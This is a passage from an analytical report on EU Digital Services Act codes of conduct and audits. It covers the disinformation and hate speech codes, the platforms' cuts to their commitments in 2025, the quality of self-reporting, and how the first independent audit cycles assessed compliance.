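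Griffin concludes that codes in practice create legal obligations for designated services, and that participation is "all but inescapable". Articles 34 and 35 are so vague that the Commission has wide discretion over what satisfies them. Signing a code is probably the simplest way to show good faith, and a bad audit of code commitments could point to an infringement. She also cites Věra Jourová, then a Commission vice-president, who warned that Twitter would face vigorous scrutiny after it left the disinformation code in 2023.

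Griffin is right about the incentives, but "inescapable" seems too strong. Jourová threatened scrutiny but no penalty for leaving. Signatories of the disinformation code choose their commitments one by one, explain why the others are not relevant to their services, and can withdraw from the whole code by giving notice. Democracy Reporting International recorded that large platforms dropped commitments before the code came under the DSA. A designated service that stays outside a code runs a greater risk of investigation and has to defend its own measures without an agreed text. This pressure is strong, but a company with good lawyers and little fear of the Commission can resist it.

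### What codes are for

The DSA refers to codes in various places, and Griffin identifies five functions they serve. Codes make vague duties concrete, as in the Slovak example. They give auditors and regulators something definite to check. They can help to remedy an infringement, through the action plans under Article 75. They also involve people from outside the platforms. An advertising code, for instance, can include advertisers and the software companies that help decide where advertisements appear, although the DSA's own advertising duties apply only to platforms. Lastly, codes give the Commission a mandate for future action on subjects such as the protection of minors, and the public can hold it to that promise.

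Her case for codes rests largely on the weaknesses of the alternatives. If nobody spells out the details, each company decides which risks matter and may pick the ones that are cheap to fix. The Commission can issue guidelines under Article 35(3), but then an executive body would decide how platforms should treat lawful speech. Courts are more independent but slow. Judges were still settling whether Meta had a legal basis for its targeted advertising five years after the EU's data protection law took effect.

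A code can also keep up with technology better than legislation can. Less than a year after the EU passed the DSA, commentators were pointing out that it had not anticipated the spread of generative AI. Griffin thinks codes are most promising for regulating the design of services, which the DSA covers in little detail. Platforms have successfully tested prompts that ask users to reconsider an abusive comment before posting it, but she doubts they will use such measures consistently unless regulation gives them a reason to.

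### Technical standards and crisis protocols

The DSA provides for two other voluntary instruments, which have narrower purposes.

| | Codes of conduct | Technical standards | Crisis protocols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Articles 45 to 47 | Article 44 | Article 48 |
| Who writes them? | Companies and other participants | European and international standards bodies | Platforms, with the Commission and, where appropriate, national authorities |
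| What do they contain? | Commitments to reduce a risk or improve a service | Common formats and methods, such as a way to submit notices of illegal content | Steps for an emergency, such as displaying official information prominently |
| Does the yearly audit cover them? | Yes, except accessibility codes | Not as a separate item | Yes |
| Do they create a presumption of compliance? | No | No | No |

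Standards suit problems with technical answers. If every platform accepts notices of illegal content in the same electronic format, an organisation that reports hundreds of posts can build one tool instead of one for each platform. Article 44 lists ten subjects for such standards, including audit methods and the protection of minors. Codes have to address questions that a standard for sending notices cannot settle, such as how much hateful material a recommendation system may spread before the company has to change the system.

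Crisis protocols are for extraordinary threats to public security or health. The Board may recommend that the Commission start drawing one up. Each protocol must define what triggers it, how long it lasts and how it protects freedom of expression. The Commission must ask participants to revise a protocol that does not work or lacks such protection, a firmer duty than its option to "invite" action when signatories neglect a code. As of November 2025, Interface knew of no protocol that had been fully activated. It also pointed out that Article 48 does not specify who decides which information is trustworthy enough to display.

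These protocols differ from the crisis response mechanism in Article 36, which is compulsory. Under that article, the Commission can order designated services, for up to three months, to assess and reduce their part in a serious threat, though the companies choose the specific measures.

### Who has the time and the influence to write a code

Good codes take a lot of work. Griffin reports that the last revision of the disinformation code took just over a year and involved 34 parties. The war in Ukraine caused part of the delay because it occupied many of the same officials and platform staff. Signatories then had to keep writing reports and taking part in the permanent task-force that oversees the code. She concludes that regulators, companies and civil society groups cannot realistically write detailed codes on several subjects at once.

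Someone has to choose which harms a code will cover, and the choice may depend more on politics than on the size of the harm. Governments cared about disinformation because of the pandemic and the war, and many people thought it unwise to legislate against lawful speech, so a code was attractive. Griffin fears that harassment and hate speech will not get the same effort. Even a very detailed code has limits, because outsiders can specify a result but seldom know which teams or systems a company would have to change to achieve it.

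Her other worry is capture, in which a regulated industry shapes the rules to suit itself. The largest companies can send lawyers and policy staff to every meeting, while a small organisation may lack the money or language skills to follow an EU-wide negotiation. The negotiations may not address a problem confined to one country, since the DSA provides only for EU-level codes. Rival companies negotiating together can jointly offer a low standard and agree on technical methods that suit large companies but burden small ones. Such a negotiation is likely to produce a code that restates what the big platforms already do.

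Of the 42 signatories to the disinformation code by February 2025, 18 were fact-checkers or civil society and research groups, but the platforms hold the data and run the systems that the code covers. Some of these groups may also depend on the platforms for money. Griffin notes that large platform companies fund many of the academics and campaigners who are supposed to scrutinise them. In the disinformation code itself, platforms promise to pay fact-checkers for their work. The payment is fair, but it makes a fact-checker's position in a dispute with a platform more delicate.

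The Commission chairs the task-force, which decides by consensus. One large platform can therefore block a tougher indicator, and a small charity can block a weaker one. But if the charity does so, the platform can still remove the commitment from its own list after discussing it with the task-force.

Griffin's account of capture is mostly a forecast. She infers it from unequal resources and complaints by civil society groups, and does not compare successive drafts to see who changed what. That comparison would be hard, since both she and Interface describe the drafting as opaque. Some of the disinformation code's wording fits her forecast. Companies promise "meaningful metrics" or "commercially feasible" steps, and an industry negotiator would have good reason to want both phrases, but a careful drafter might also choose them for a text that has to suit a search engine, a messaging service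 and a video platform.

She also worries about the Commission's influence. Through its guidance and invitations, the Commission can steer a supposedly private text and so shape the treatment of lawful speech without a vote in Parliament. The two dangers can occur together, since a code might cover a subject that fits the Commission's political priorities while its details suit the companies.

Part of the answer is to demand less from small participants, as the disinformation code does by letting smaller services adopt proportionate measures and use a simpler reporting template. Griffin also wants open drafting, more participants from outside Brussels and the large western member states, and an independent expert to stop the biggest companies from dominating the talks. But an independent expert oversaw the negotiations for the last revision of the disinformation code, and by Griffin's own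 account the process still largely excluded civil society.

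## Getting platforms to sign and to stay

Companies can choose how much of the disinformation code to sign, and for years those that broke their commitments risked little more than bad publicity. In January 2025, a few months before that was due to change, several of the largest companies reduced their commitments.

### Two codes older than the Act

The hate speech code dates from May 2016, when Facebook, Twitter, YouTube and Microsoft agreed to counter illegal hate speech on their services. Eight more signatories joined over the following years, and by January 2025 seven of the 12 ran designated platforms, according to the European Commission. A revised version came under the DSA that month. Meta, Google, TikTok and X (formerly Twitter) signed it, as Weatherbed reported in *X, Facebook, Instagram, and YouTube sign EU pledge to tackle hate speech*.

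The disinformation code began in 2018 and had more early problems. The European Commission's *Find out more about recent measures to strengthen the Code of Practice* reports that a 2020 assessment found that companies applied the code incompletely and that practice varied between platforms and countries. A stronger version followed in 2022 in response. Its signatories had always intended to bring it under the DSA, and the change took effect on 1 July 2025. The European Commission's *Commission endorses the integration of the voluntary Code of Practice on Disinformation* explains that this date was chosen to align the code with the yearly audits.

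Until then, no auditor had to check whether a company kept its commitments. Bing's 2024 audit report (Microsoft, 2024) contains no opinion on codes of conduct because the requirement did not yet exist.

### Sign it all, sign some of it, or stay out

A designated service that signs every relevant measure can claim what the European Commission calls "full adherence", which earns the most credit. It can instead sign only some measures and list them in a public subscription document, with its reasons for leaving out the rest. The auditors then check only the measures it signed. A service can also decline to sign and defend its own measures, without an audit under the code.

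The Code of Conduct on Disinformation makes it slightly easier to drop a measure than to decline it. A company may decline a measure that is not "relevant or pertinent" to its service, but it may later drop one that is no longer "relevant, pertinent and practicable". The addition of "practicable" helps a company that finds a measure difficult, even if the measure clearly concerns its service. The code also let signatories revise their lists just before the conversion.

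### X leaves one code and signs the other

Twitter was the first large platform to leave the EU's disinformation code. In February 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought the company, the Commission said Twitter's report under the code contained too little data and no commitment to empower fact-checkers. Twitter was the only major platform to submit an incomplete report, according to The Irish Times' *Twitter withdraws from EU disinformation code, commissioner says* (2023).

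Thierry Breton, then the EU's internal market commissioner, announced the departure on Twitter on 26 May. "You can run but you can't hide," he wrote in a post quoted in *Musk's Twitter Ditches EU Code of Practice on Disinformation* (Hendrix, 2023). He added that fighting disinformation would become a legal obligation under the DSA on 25 August and that his teams would be ready to enforce it.

The Commission opened an investigation of X that December that covered X's efforts against disinformation, among other subjects, according to Digital Journal's *Facebook, TikTok harden EU commitment to tackle disinformation*. The investigation concerned duties under the Act that X would also have had as a signatory, so it would be a mistake to read it as a penalty for leaving. As of November 2025, Interface knew of no case in which the Commission had treated a failure to follow a code as a breach of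 Article 35.

X nevertheless signed the revised hate speech code in January 2025. One likely reason is that the hate speech code covers illegal material, so signing it added little to what X already had to do. Most disinformation is lawful, so a platform that signs the disinformation code takes on work that no statute specifies.

### The cuts of January 2025

No other platform had followed X all the way out by November 2025. Google, Microsoft, Meta and TikTok remained signatories and shortened their lists instead. Democracy Reporting International compared what eleven of their services had signed in 2022 with what they signed in January 2025. It counted a measure once for every service that accepted it, so a measure that both Facebook and Instagram signed counts twice. Added up by company, its figures are:

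| Company | Services | Measures in 2022 | Measures in 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Bing, LinkedIn, Microsoft Advertising | 223 | 101 | −55% |
| TikTok | TikTok | 114 | 72 | −37% |
| Google | Search, YouTube, Google Advertising | 216 | 155 | −28% |
| Meta | Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, Messenger | 292 | 253 | −13% |
| Total | | 845 | 581 | −31% |

An earlier set of slides, Democracy Reporting International's *Analysis of CoP Commitments* (2025), breaks the cuts down by topic. With the small corrections that the organisation made afterwards, the breakdown looks like this:

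| Topic | Measures in 2022 | Measures in 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking | 73 | 26 | −64% |
| Political advertising | 105 | 47 | −55% |
| Support for researchers | 82 | 39 | −52% |
| Keeping advertising money away from disinformation | 73 | 45 | −38% |
| Tools and information for users | 110 | 74 | −33% |
| Fake accounts and other manipulation | 47 | 42 | −11% |
| Running the code and reporting on it | 355 | 308 | −13% |

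The overall fall of 31% understates the change because it includes the last row, which consists of promises to attend the task-force, maintain a website and file reports. The measures that deal with disinformation directly fell by 44%, from 490 to 273. More than half of the platforms' remaining promises are about administering the code.

Of the 264 lost measures, the 48 on political advertising are the easiest cuts to defend. Google Advertising and TikTok each dropped all 24 of their measures in this area because they do not accept political advertisements. But Democracy Reporting International argues that a ban is also a policy and that the public should know how well it works. It had found political actors getting round TikTok's ban during elections in Romania. TikTok said it would try to keep publishing its enforcement figures, though it no longer has a commitment to do so.

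The platforms mostly kept their measures on fake accounts, except Bing, which dropped nearly all of its measures on manipulation. Companies probably fight fake accounts for commercial reasons as well, since advertisers do not want to pay for an audience of bots. By contrast, every platform abandoned Commitment 27, under which they would have funded an independent body to vet researchers who ask for data. The European Digital Media Observatory had already begun setting up that body.

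### The reasons companies gave

Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, told the Commission in a letter on 16 January 2025 that building fact-checks into Google's services "simply isn't appropriate or effective", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025). He wrote that Google would leave all the fact-checking commitments before the code came under the DSA, and he pointed to alternatives, such as a feature that lets some YouTube users add notes to videos. In the subscription document it filed later, Google says that Search and YouTube have other ways for users to judge accuracy but does not list them.

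According to Axios, Google had never used fact-checking to moderate content. *The Moment of Truth for the Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2025), from the European Fact-Checking Standards Network (EFCSN), an association of almost 60 fact-checking organisations, similarly states that YouTube never took real steps to carry out its promises. If so, the original signature had little effect on YouTube, and the withdrawal changed little there while making the public record more accurate.

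For years, Google Search showed short fact-check summaries when people searched for a debunked claim. By Google's own figures, these appeared more than 120 million times every six months in the EU. In June 2025, Google announced that it would retire the feature. According to EFCSN, Google did not inform the task-force.

LinkedIn (2025) said that people who spread disinformation target it less than other platforms, and that the fact-checking measures were out of proportion to its risks. There is good evidence that its risks are lower. A study led by the fact-checking group Science Feedback found misinformation in about 2% of LinkedIn posts on matters of public interest in four EU countries, compared with 8% on YouTube and about 20% on TikTok (reported in EFCSN's *The Great Retreat*, 2026).

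But in its August 2024 risk assessment, LinkedIn rated the overall risk from election misinformation as "high" and listed external fact-checkers among its ways of reducing it. Democracy Reporting International is right to call this inconsistent. A low average can hide a serious risk around an election, and LinkedIn's assessors seem to have thought so too. EFCSN adds that the code does not list lack of proportion as a reason for dropping a measure. That is true of the wording, though a lawyer could argue that the word "practicable" covers it.

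Bing argued that it does not host users' content. EFCSN's strong reply was that the code contains provisions written for search engines and that Microsoft helped to negotiate them.

LinkedIn also gave "auditing challenges" as a reason for dropping measures on media literacy and safe design, and complained that such terms were vague. The complaint has some merit, but the code includes indicators, such as how many times users saw a media literacy tool, and the law's requirement for "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures is no easier to audit.

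### Did the audits cause the cuts?

The timing and LinkedIn's explanation both suggest that they did. WhatsApp and Messenger, which Democracy Reporting International describes as in principle outside the DSA's scope, lost only three measures each. Microsoft Advertising is harder to explain this way. It made the deepest cut, from 49 measures to 21, yet it is not a designated service and so faced no yearly DSA audit. Microsoft (2025) linked its position to the conversion and to its not being designated, so the change in legal status may have mattered more than the audits themselves.

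The rival explanation is political. Interface thinks that platforms had reason to please the new US administration, which was hostile to the DSA. On 7 January 2025, Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States. Yet Meta made the smallest cuts of the four companies. Several of the same platforms also accepted the revised hate speech code that month, a contrast that Agence Europe's *Major platforms scale back their fact-checking commitments under European Code of Practice* calls paradoxical. The companies were evidently not trying to escape every European code. The two possible causes arose in the same month, and the published documents do not show how much each contributed.

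### Passing an audit by promising less

Suppose a code has ten measures that suit video platforms, and Platform A and Platform B each carry out the same six. Platform A signed up to all ten, and Platform B to only those six. Their users get the same protection, but the auditors report four failures at Platform A and none at Platform B. Platform A has to respond to the auditors' recommendations, while Platform B can advertise a clean result.

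A company therefore benefits under the code from dropping its hardest measures before the auditors arrive. Interface warns that a platform could then use the audit result to defend its record, even though the audit left out everything the platform had dropped. A company that signs a measure it may struggle to meet also risks a worse report than one that doesn't sign it.

Platform B does give something up, because the Commission offers credit for full adherence. The code's preamble refers to signing "all Commitments and Measures relevant and pertinent" to a service. EFCSN therefore argues that companies that dropped the fact-checking chapter should lose the code's protection. But if Platform B can persuade the Commission that the other four measures were never relevant to its service, it can still claim full adherence. This may be why the companies' explanations follow the code's wording so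 closely. A company that called a measure relevant but too expensive would weaken its claim to credit.

The European Commission's opinion, quoted in EFCSN's *A step towards a safer information space in Europe* (2025), calls the commitments "interlinked" and says the code works best when signatories implement it in full. The Commission nevertheless endorsed the code three weeks after publishing the shortened lists. An EU official quoted in the Digital Journal report said of Meta that "we cannot force them to stay", so the Commission could hardly have insisted on the old lists.

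A platform that drops a measure from the code still has its duty under Article 35, and auditors check that duty separately. This is the usual reply to the companies, which Breton put as "obligations remain". It is legally correct but helps less in practice, because the remaining duty is vague and the code was supposed to make it concrete. Without an agreed measure, the Commission has to show that a platform's own methods are inadequate, and it may have fewer figures to show it with. For example, according to Democracy Reporting International, reports under the code were the only source of numbers on how many researchers had applied to each platform for data and how many it had turned down.

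EFCSN went further in September 2025 and called the withdrawals, in many cases, "actual evidence" of non-compliance. By March 2026 it said more cautiously that the withdrawals indicate the platforms "might not be fully compliant". The later wording is better because the DSA does not require fact-checking, and a platform could in principle reduce the same risk another way. EFCSN's members also have a stake in the matter, since many fact-checkers depend on money from platforms.

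### Who has stayed

In March 2026, Meta and TikTok were still in the fact-checking chapter, while Google Search, YouTube, Bing and LinkedIn were not. Neither remaining company has made a firm promise. Meta says it will keep reviewing whether the chapter suits Facebook and Instagram as it introduces Community Notes, a system in which users write and rate corrections. TikTok accepts some of the measures only if similar services do the same.

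TikTok's condition resembles the threat in the three-lab example, but in that example each lab gained from the others' compliance. TikTok would probably leave if Meta did, yet that prospect gives Meta hardly any reason to stay, because Meta gains little when TikTok pays fact-checkers.

Platforms may stay because of the law. *Accountability in name only*, a peer-reviewed study based on platforms' reports and a survey of fact-checkers in 21 EU countries, concludes that the DSA seems to be the only thing keeping platforms' fact-checking programmes going in Europe. The survey did not test this directly, but Meta offers some support for it, having kept its European programme after announcing the end of its American one.

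The Commission has found it easier to recruit organisations that do not run platforms. QuotaClimat, a French group that works on climate information, joined the code in October 2026 at the Commission's invitation (Torrente, 2026, *QuotaClimat rejoint le Code de conduite sur la désinformation du DSA*). Microsoft's latest report for Bing, *EU Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2026), still relies on the shortened list of January 2025.

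## Measuring and auditing whether companies comply

Microsoft wrote the Bing report about its own service. Self-reports like this are the cheapest way to check whether a company keeps its commitments, but also the easiest for the company to shape. The EU therefore also relies on outsiders who test the services and auditors who examine the companies from the inside.

If a platform has promised to remove fake accounts, it can publish the number it removed. An auditor can ask for the removal logs and repeat the count, but the platform chooses and pays the auditor. A researcher can test the promise without the platform's help by buying 1,000 fake followers and counting how many are still there a month later. This test covers only the followers she bought, so she learns far less than the auditor can.

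### What companies report about themselves

*But did they really?* (Mündges and Park, 2024) was the first thorough check of the platforms' reports under the disinformation code. Mündges, Park and a group of colleagues read the 859 pages that five companies had published in early 2023. For each measure, two people judged whether the written answers and the figures were complete, and graded the response from 1 (poor) to 3 (good). The lead authors then settled any disagreements.

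| Company | Measures with incomplete written answers | Measures with missing or unsuitable figures | Average grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 44% | 53% | 2.1 |
| Meta | 52% | 65% | 2.0 |
| TikTok | 43% | 50% | 2.0 |
| Microsoft | 54% | 59% | 1.9 |
| Twitter | 100% | 100% | 1.0 |
| All five | 55% | 64% | 1.9 |

An answer counted as incomplete if it lacked even one detail, so the percentages look worse than the grades. But some answers were entirely off topic. For example, the code called for tools that help users think critically about what they read, and Instagram described a campaign about privacy settings and screen time.

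The figures could be just as unhelpful. TikTok reported that 0.0067% of its monthly users were fake accounts, while Meta reported about 5% for its own platforms. On a service with 100 million users, those rates would mean 6,700 and 5 million fake accounts. Mündges and Park found TikTok's number implausibly low, though TikTok may have had fewer fake accounts than Meta. To measure fake followers, LinkedIn counted the fake accounts that followed anyone, so an account that followed 500 people counted once.

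Responses on support for researchers got the lowest average grade, 1.6. Political advertising got the highest, 2.2, though three of the five companies had opted out of most of that chapter.

These were the companies' first reports under the stronger code, and grading them involved some judgement. The study checked only whether companies had answered the questions, not whether the answers were true. The code called for indicators of how much disinformation there was on each platform and whether it was falling, but the signatories missed their own deadline for them.

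The code also left responsibility for outside monitoring unclear. It named the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO) and a group of media regulators as partners but did not specify what each would do. EDMO later evaluated four companies' reports for the first half of 2024 in *Implementing the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2025).

In March 2026, the platforms published their first reports since the code came under the DSA, according to the European Commission's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2026). The reports cover July to December 2025 and have separate chapters on the war in Ukraine and on elections. The yearly audit now covers the measures a company has signed up to, so someone outside the company has to check the figures in these reports.

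TikTok states in its report that it did not sign Measure 1.5, under which companies let outside auditors check their figures on disinformation and advertising money. The DSA's auditors can still demand data from TikTok on the commitments it did sign.

### Mystery shoppers for hate speech

Outside organisations regularly test compliance with the hate speech code. For up to six weeks, non-profit or public bodies with expertise in hate speech report posts they consider illegal and record how quickly each platform responds. The code sets a minimum of half the notices handled within 24 hours, and signatories have also promised to make their best efforts to reach two thirds, according to EUbusiness.

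The first test under the revised code ran from early November to mid-December 2025. All the signatories agreed to take part, but only Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube received relevant notices. These platforms met the commitment to review most notices within 24 hours, according to the European Commission's *First results published under the revised Code of Conduct* (2026). EUbusiness reported that companies assessed about 90% of notices within 24 hours in the fifth round of the old test, in 2020.

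The Commission changed the method so much that it warns against comparing the new results with the old ones, and "most" could mean 51% or 95%, so the new results don't show a decline. But a platform that reviewed 90% of notices within a day in 2020 could become much slower and still meet the target.

Every platform in the test except X considered a significant share of the notices disputed or mistaken. How the organisers treat these cases can determine whether a platform meets the target. If monitors send 100 notices and a platform reviews 45 within a day, it misses the target. If the organisers then exclude 20 of the other 55 as errors, the platform has reviewed 45 out of 80 within a day, or 56%, and passes.

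The platforms have a reasonable complaint. Many of the errors apparently arose because monitors used the wrong reporting channel, and a notice sent to the wrong place is a poor test of how fast the right team works. But somebody has to decide which notices were wrong, and the monitors are probably in a weak position to dispute that decision. Michalon (2025), in *The role of civil society organisations in co-regulating online hate speech*, concluded that such groups are still only third-party participants in the scheme.

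### How an independent audit works

An audit starts with the company choosing its auditor. Article 37 of the DSA sets conditions intended to keep the auditor independent:

- The auditor must not have sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to do so for 12 months afterwards.
- It may not audit the same company under the DSA for more than ten years in a row.
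- Its fee may not depend on the result.

The auditor also needs proven expertise, objectivity and professional ethics. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) adds the practical rules. The company itself must check that its candidate meets the conditions. A firm that has recently moderated content for a platform or advised it on DSA compliance should not audit that platform, but the accountants who audit the platform's financial statements may. Several firms can share the work and combine their expertise, as long as each is independent.

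The company and the auditors then sign an agreement that lists every duty and commitment the audit will cover and sets a timetable and a procedure for settling disputes. They attach it to the audit report. The company must give the auditors access to its data, computer systems, test environments, staff and premises, and to relevant contractors such as outside moderators. It may not influence the auditors' methods, samples or conclusions.

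Before the testing starts, the company also hands over a description of its internal controls and the benchmarks it uses to measure its own compliance. The auditors must base their criteria on these benchmarks. Suppose a law requires a platform to answer complaints in good time, and the platform takes this to mean within ten days. The auditors would check whether it meets its ten-day limit. If it does, but they think ten days is too slow, they can still find the platform compliant and record a remark on the benchmark.

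This arrangement gives companies a lot of influence over the test. The regulation is stricter about systemic risks. For these, auditors must assess whether a company's measures are reasonable, proportionate and effective, partly by comparing the risk before and after the company introduced them. This gives auditors a legal basis for going beyond the company's benchmark, at least on the most important duties.

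In an audit of compliance with a code of conduct, the company gives the auditors a list of the commitments it has signed and its data on them. The auditors must measure the code's performance indicators and check that the company's reported figures are accurate. An auditor who did this properly would have questioned TikTok's reported figure of 0.0067%.

### How much the auditors need to test

The auditors have to estimate how likely they are to reach a wrong conclusion, and plan their tests accordingly. The regulation names three risks for them to consider, and financial auditors traditionally combine the same three in a formula:

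audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent risk is the chance that something goes wrong because of the nature of the service and the duty. Control risk is the chance that the company's own checks fail to catch it, and detection risk is the chance that the auditors miss it too. The auditors wrongly pass a company only if all three things happen.

For example, auditors of a platform that receives thousands of reports of illegal posts every day might put the inherent risk of serious mishandling at 0.8 and the control risk at 0.5. If they want an audit risk of no more than 5%, the detection risk, which is the chance that their tests miss the problem, can be at most 0.05 ÷ (0.8 × 0.5) = 0.125, or 12.5%.

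Auditors can turn this into a sample size. Suppose the platform mishandles 5% of reports. If the auditors pick *n* reports at random, the chance that they see no mishandled report is about 0.95 to the power of *n*, which falls below 12.5% once *n* reaches 41.

| Inherent risk | Control risk | Acceptable detection risk | Reports to examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 12.5% | 41 |
| 0.8 | 1.0 | 6.25% | 55 |
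| 0.4 | 0.5 | 25% | 28 |

The middle row is for a platform whose own checks are useless. The bottom row shows that auditors can do about a third less work if they decide the platform is half as risky as they first thought. Nobody can measure these risks precisely, so an auditor who wants a cheap audit can get one by choosing optimistic estimates. A reader should look at the reasons for the risk estimates before the sample size.

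(The EU regulation contains neither the formula nor the 5% target. It asks for a "high but not absolute" level of assurance. Its definition of audit risk also includes failing a company that has complied, which the formula leaves out.)

Random sampling works well for reports of illegal posts because each report is a separate record. It is harder to use on a recommendation system that shows every user something different. The regulation directs auditors to consider the groups of users that personalisation creates. Auditors must always test the company's internal controls and analyse whether the company complies, but they have to test an algorithm directly only if they have reasonable doubts or consider it necessary.

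In the first year, auditors made little use of that option. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examined how the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok assessed compliance with the rules on recommendations, advertising to minors and the use of sensitive data in advertising. It found inconsistent methods and little technical depth. The auditors had followed an international assurance standard that relies on techniques such as reading documents, interviewing staff, watching a process and repeating a procedure. These techniques are less suited to a system that changes constantly and responds to each user than to a company's accounts, where a control that works today will probably work tomorrow.

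Solarova and colleagues cite a test of the explanations TikTok gives users for recommending videos. TikTok gave the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything. An auditor who only checked that each video came with an explanation would have missed the false ones.

The researchers want auditors to create simulated users and observe what the algorithm shows them. The regulation already allows this, and mentions simulated environments, data scraping and adversarial testing. This would improve audits, but the same paper reports that small choices, such as how long a simulated user stays online, can change the result, so two competent auditors could still disagree.

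### Three opinions and a reply

For every duty and commitment, the auditors reach one of three conclusions.

| Conclusion | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Positive | The company complied |
| Positive with comments | The company complied, but the auditors have remarks on its benchmarks or suggest improvements that do not affect the conclusion |
| Negative | The company did not comply |

The auditors then give one overall opinion on the company's legal duties and a separate opinion on each code. A single negative conclusion makes the corresponding overall opinion negative. If they cannot reach a conclusion with enough confidence, they must explain why.

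Unless the report is entirely positive, the company has one month from receiving the recommendations to adopt an audit implementation report, which sets out how it will respond. It can refuse a recommendation, but it must give its reasons and describe any other steps it has taken to fix the problem. The company sends both reports to the Commission and the national regulator. It must also publish them within three months of receiving the audit, although it may remove confidential information.

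Each year's audit also covers whether the previous year's audit followed the rules. If the same firm did both, it is assessing its own work and must explain how it stayed objective.

### The first two years of results

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two audit cycles. KPMG audits some of the platforms itself, so it has an interest in how the audit system is perceived.

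| | First cycle (2024) | Second cycle (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Services with a published audit | 19 | 23 |
| Services with a negative overall opinion | 84% | 83% |
| Positive conclusions on individual duties | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

Most services receive a negative overall opinion even though they comply with most of their duties, because a single failure makes the overall opinion negative. A platform that complies with 47 of 50 duties fails only 6% of them but still receives a negative opinion. The overall opinion is therefore of very little use for judging how serious the problems are.

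The hardest duty to meet was telling people promptly what the platform had decided about content they reported and how they could challenge the decision. Negative conclusions on this duty rose from 15% to 43%. On the duty to reduce systemic risks, only 30% of services got a positive conclusion without comments. Another 43% got a positive conclusion with comments, 9% got a negative one, and the auditors reached no conclusion for 17%.

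KPMG describes the fall in negative conclusions from 11% to 6% as steady improvement. Some of the fall probably does reflect improvement, since companies had a year to fix what the first auditors had found. But the percentages leave out the duties on which auditors reached no conclusion, which were especially common at Facebook, Instagram and the fashion retailer Zalando. The second cycle also included four services that had not published an audit before.

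The results are a poor basis for ranking services. Stripchat, a pornography site, was the only service with a fully positive opinion, while Wikipedia went from having no negative conclusions to having a higher share of them than any other service. KPMG's counting method may partly explain Wikipedia's change. Wikipedia's auditor graded whole articles of the law, and KPMG applied each grade to every duty in the article, so one failure could count several times.

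The second cycle was also the first to cover the hate speech code. Seven designated services had signed it, and only three of them got an overall opinion on it:

| Service | Result under the hate speech code |
|---|---|
| YouTube | Negative |
| LinkedIn, Snapchat | Positive with comments |
| Facebook, Instagram | No opinion, because of Commission investigations |
| X | Mentioned in the audit, but without any conclusions |
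| TikTok | Not yet included |

YouTube's failure concerned the review and removal of illegal hate speech. Its auditor tied that conclusion to YouTube's result on the DSA's general rules for handling reports of illegal content, and LinkedIn's auditor did the same. This saves work, but it means the code audit added little to the ordinary audit's findings. Every conclusion auditors reached on the softer commitments, such as raising awareness and cooperating with other groups, was positive.

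The third cycle is the first to include the disinformation code, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, which also expected all seven services to be audited under the hate speech code this time. When Scott and Jahangir (2026) reviewed the new round of reports on 1 December 2026 in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, some companies had still not published theirs. They caution that the documents do not show whether companies are keeping users safe.

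### Eight passes on one duty

The clearest evidence about the quality of the audits comes from a fairly simple rule, Article 26(2) of the DSA. It requires platforms to let users declare that a post is commercial, such as an influencer's paid recommendation of a face cream, and to make that declaration clear to everyone who sees the post. Annabell's *DSA Audits* compared how auditors had checked this at Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, Snapchat, TikTok, X and YouTube. All eight platforms passed, four with comments.

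| What the auditors did | Audits, out of eight |
|---|---|
| Asked managers or other responsible staff how the platform handles this | 8 |
| Opened the disclosure tool as a user would | 7 |
| Inspected the code behind the tool | 5 |
| Checked whether the label was visible | 5 |
| Read the platform's policy on commercial content | 4 |
| Checked a sample of posts for the label | 2 |
| Checked the label's translation into EU languages | 2 |

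Asking the company was the only step all eight audits shared. X also passed, although it had no disclosure tool and told users to add a hashtag such as #ad.

The auditors were evidently not all testing the same thing, so a pass at one platform cannot be compared with a pass at another. The accounting firm EY did five of the eight audits, and even those varied considerably in detail. All eight results could still be correct, since the rule is short and a hashtag might satisfy it.

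Annabell's comparison also shows what a weak audit looks like. One sign is a company-supplied definition that does not clarify the legal requirement. The law requires the label to be "unambiguous", which Snapchat defined as "leaving no room for multiple interpretations". Another sign is a sample whose size is undisclosed or very small. EY mentioned samples in three of its audits without giving their size, and Deloitte reported a sample of one video for LinkedIn. An auditor may also overlook what it is supposed to test. EY's report on Pinterest does not mention the "paid partnership" label that Pinterest promotes to influencers.

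*What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) looks at the rule that a platform must assess the risks of an important new feature before launching it. The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search all recommended clearer internal policies on when to do this, which a company can adopt just by writing a document. None of the auditors said whether a particular feature should have had an assessment.

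Auditors can also be too demanding. FTI Consulting criticised X for relying only on user reports to detect undisclosed advertising, although Article 26(2) does not require platforms to look for it. FTI also recommended a proper label for commercial posts. X declined, citing FTI's positive conclusion as a reason.

### Auditors and their clients

The accounting firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits. They belong to an industry coalition, the European Contact Group, which advised auditors in many cases not to reach a conclusion on a duty if the Commission is already investigating the company over it. In the first cycle, the auditors of AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok gave no opinion on some systemic-risk duties for this reason.

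The auditors' reluctance to reach conclusions is defensible, because the Commission may hold evidence they have not seen and the regulation does not force them to conclude anything without enough assurance. Albert suspects that they also fear legal claims if the Commission later contradicts them, which is an understandable worry for a firm interpreting a new law with no settled benchmarks. It is debatable whether an accounting firm should decide how much risk to an election is acceptable. If the Commission wants stricter audits, it could start by publishing clearer criteria.

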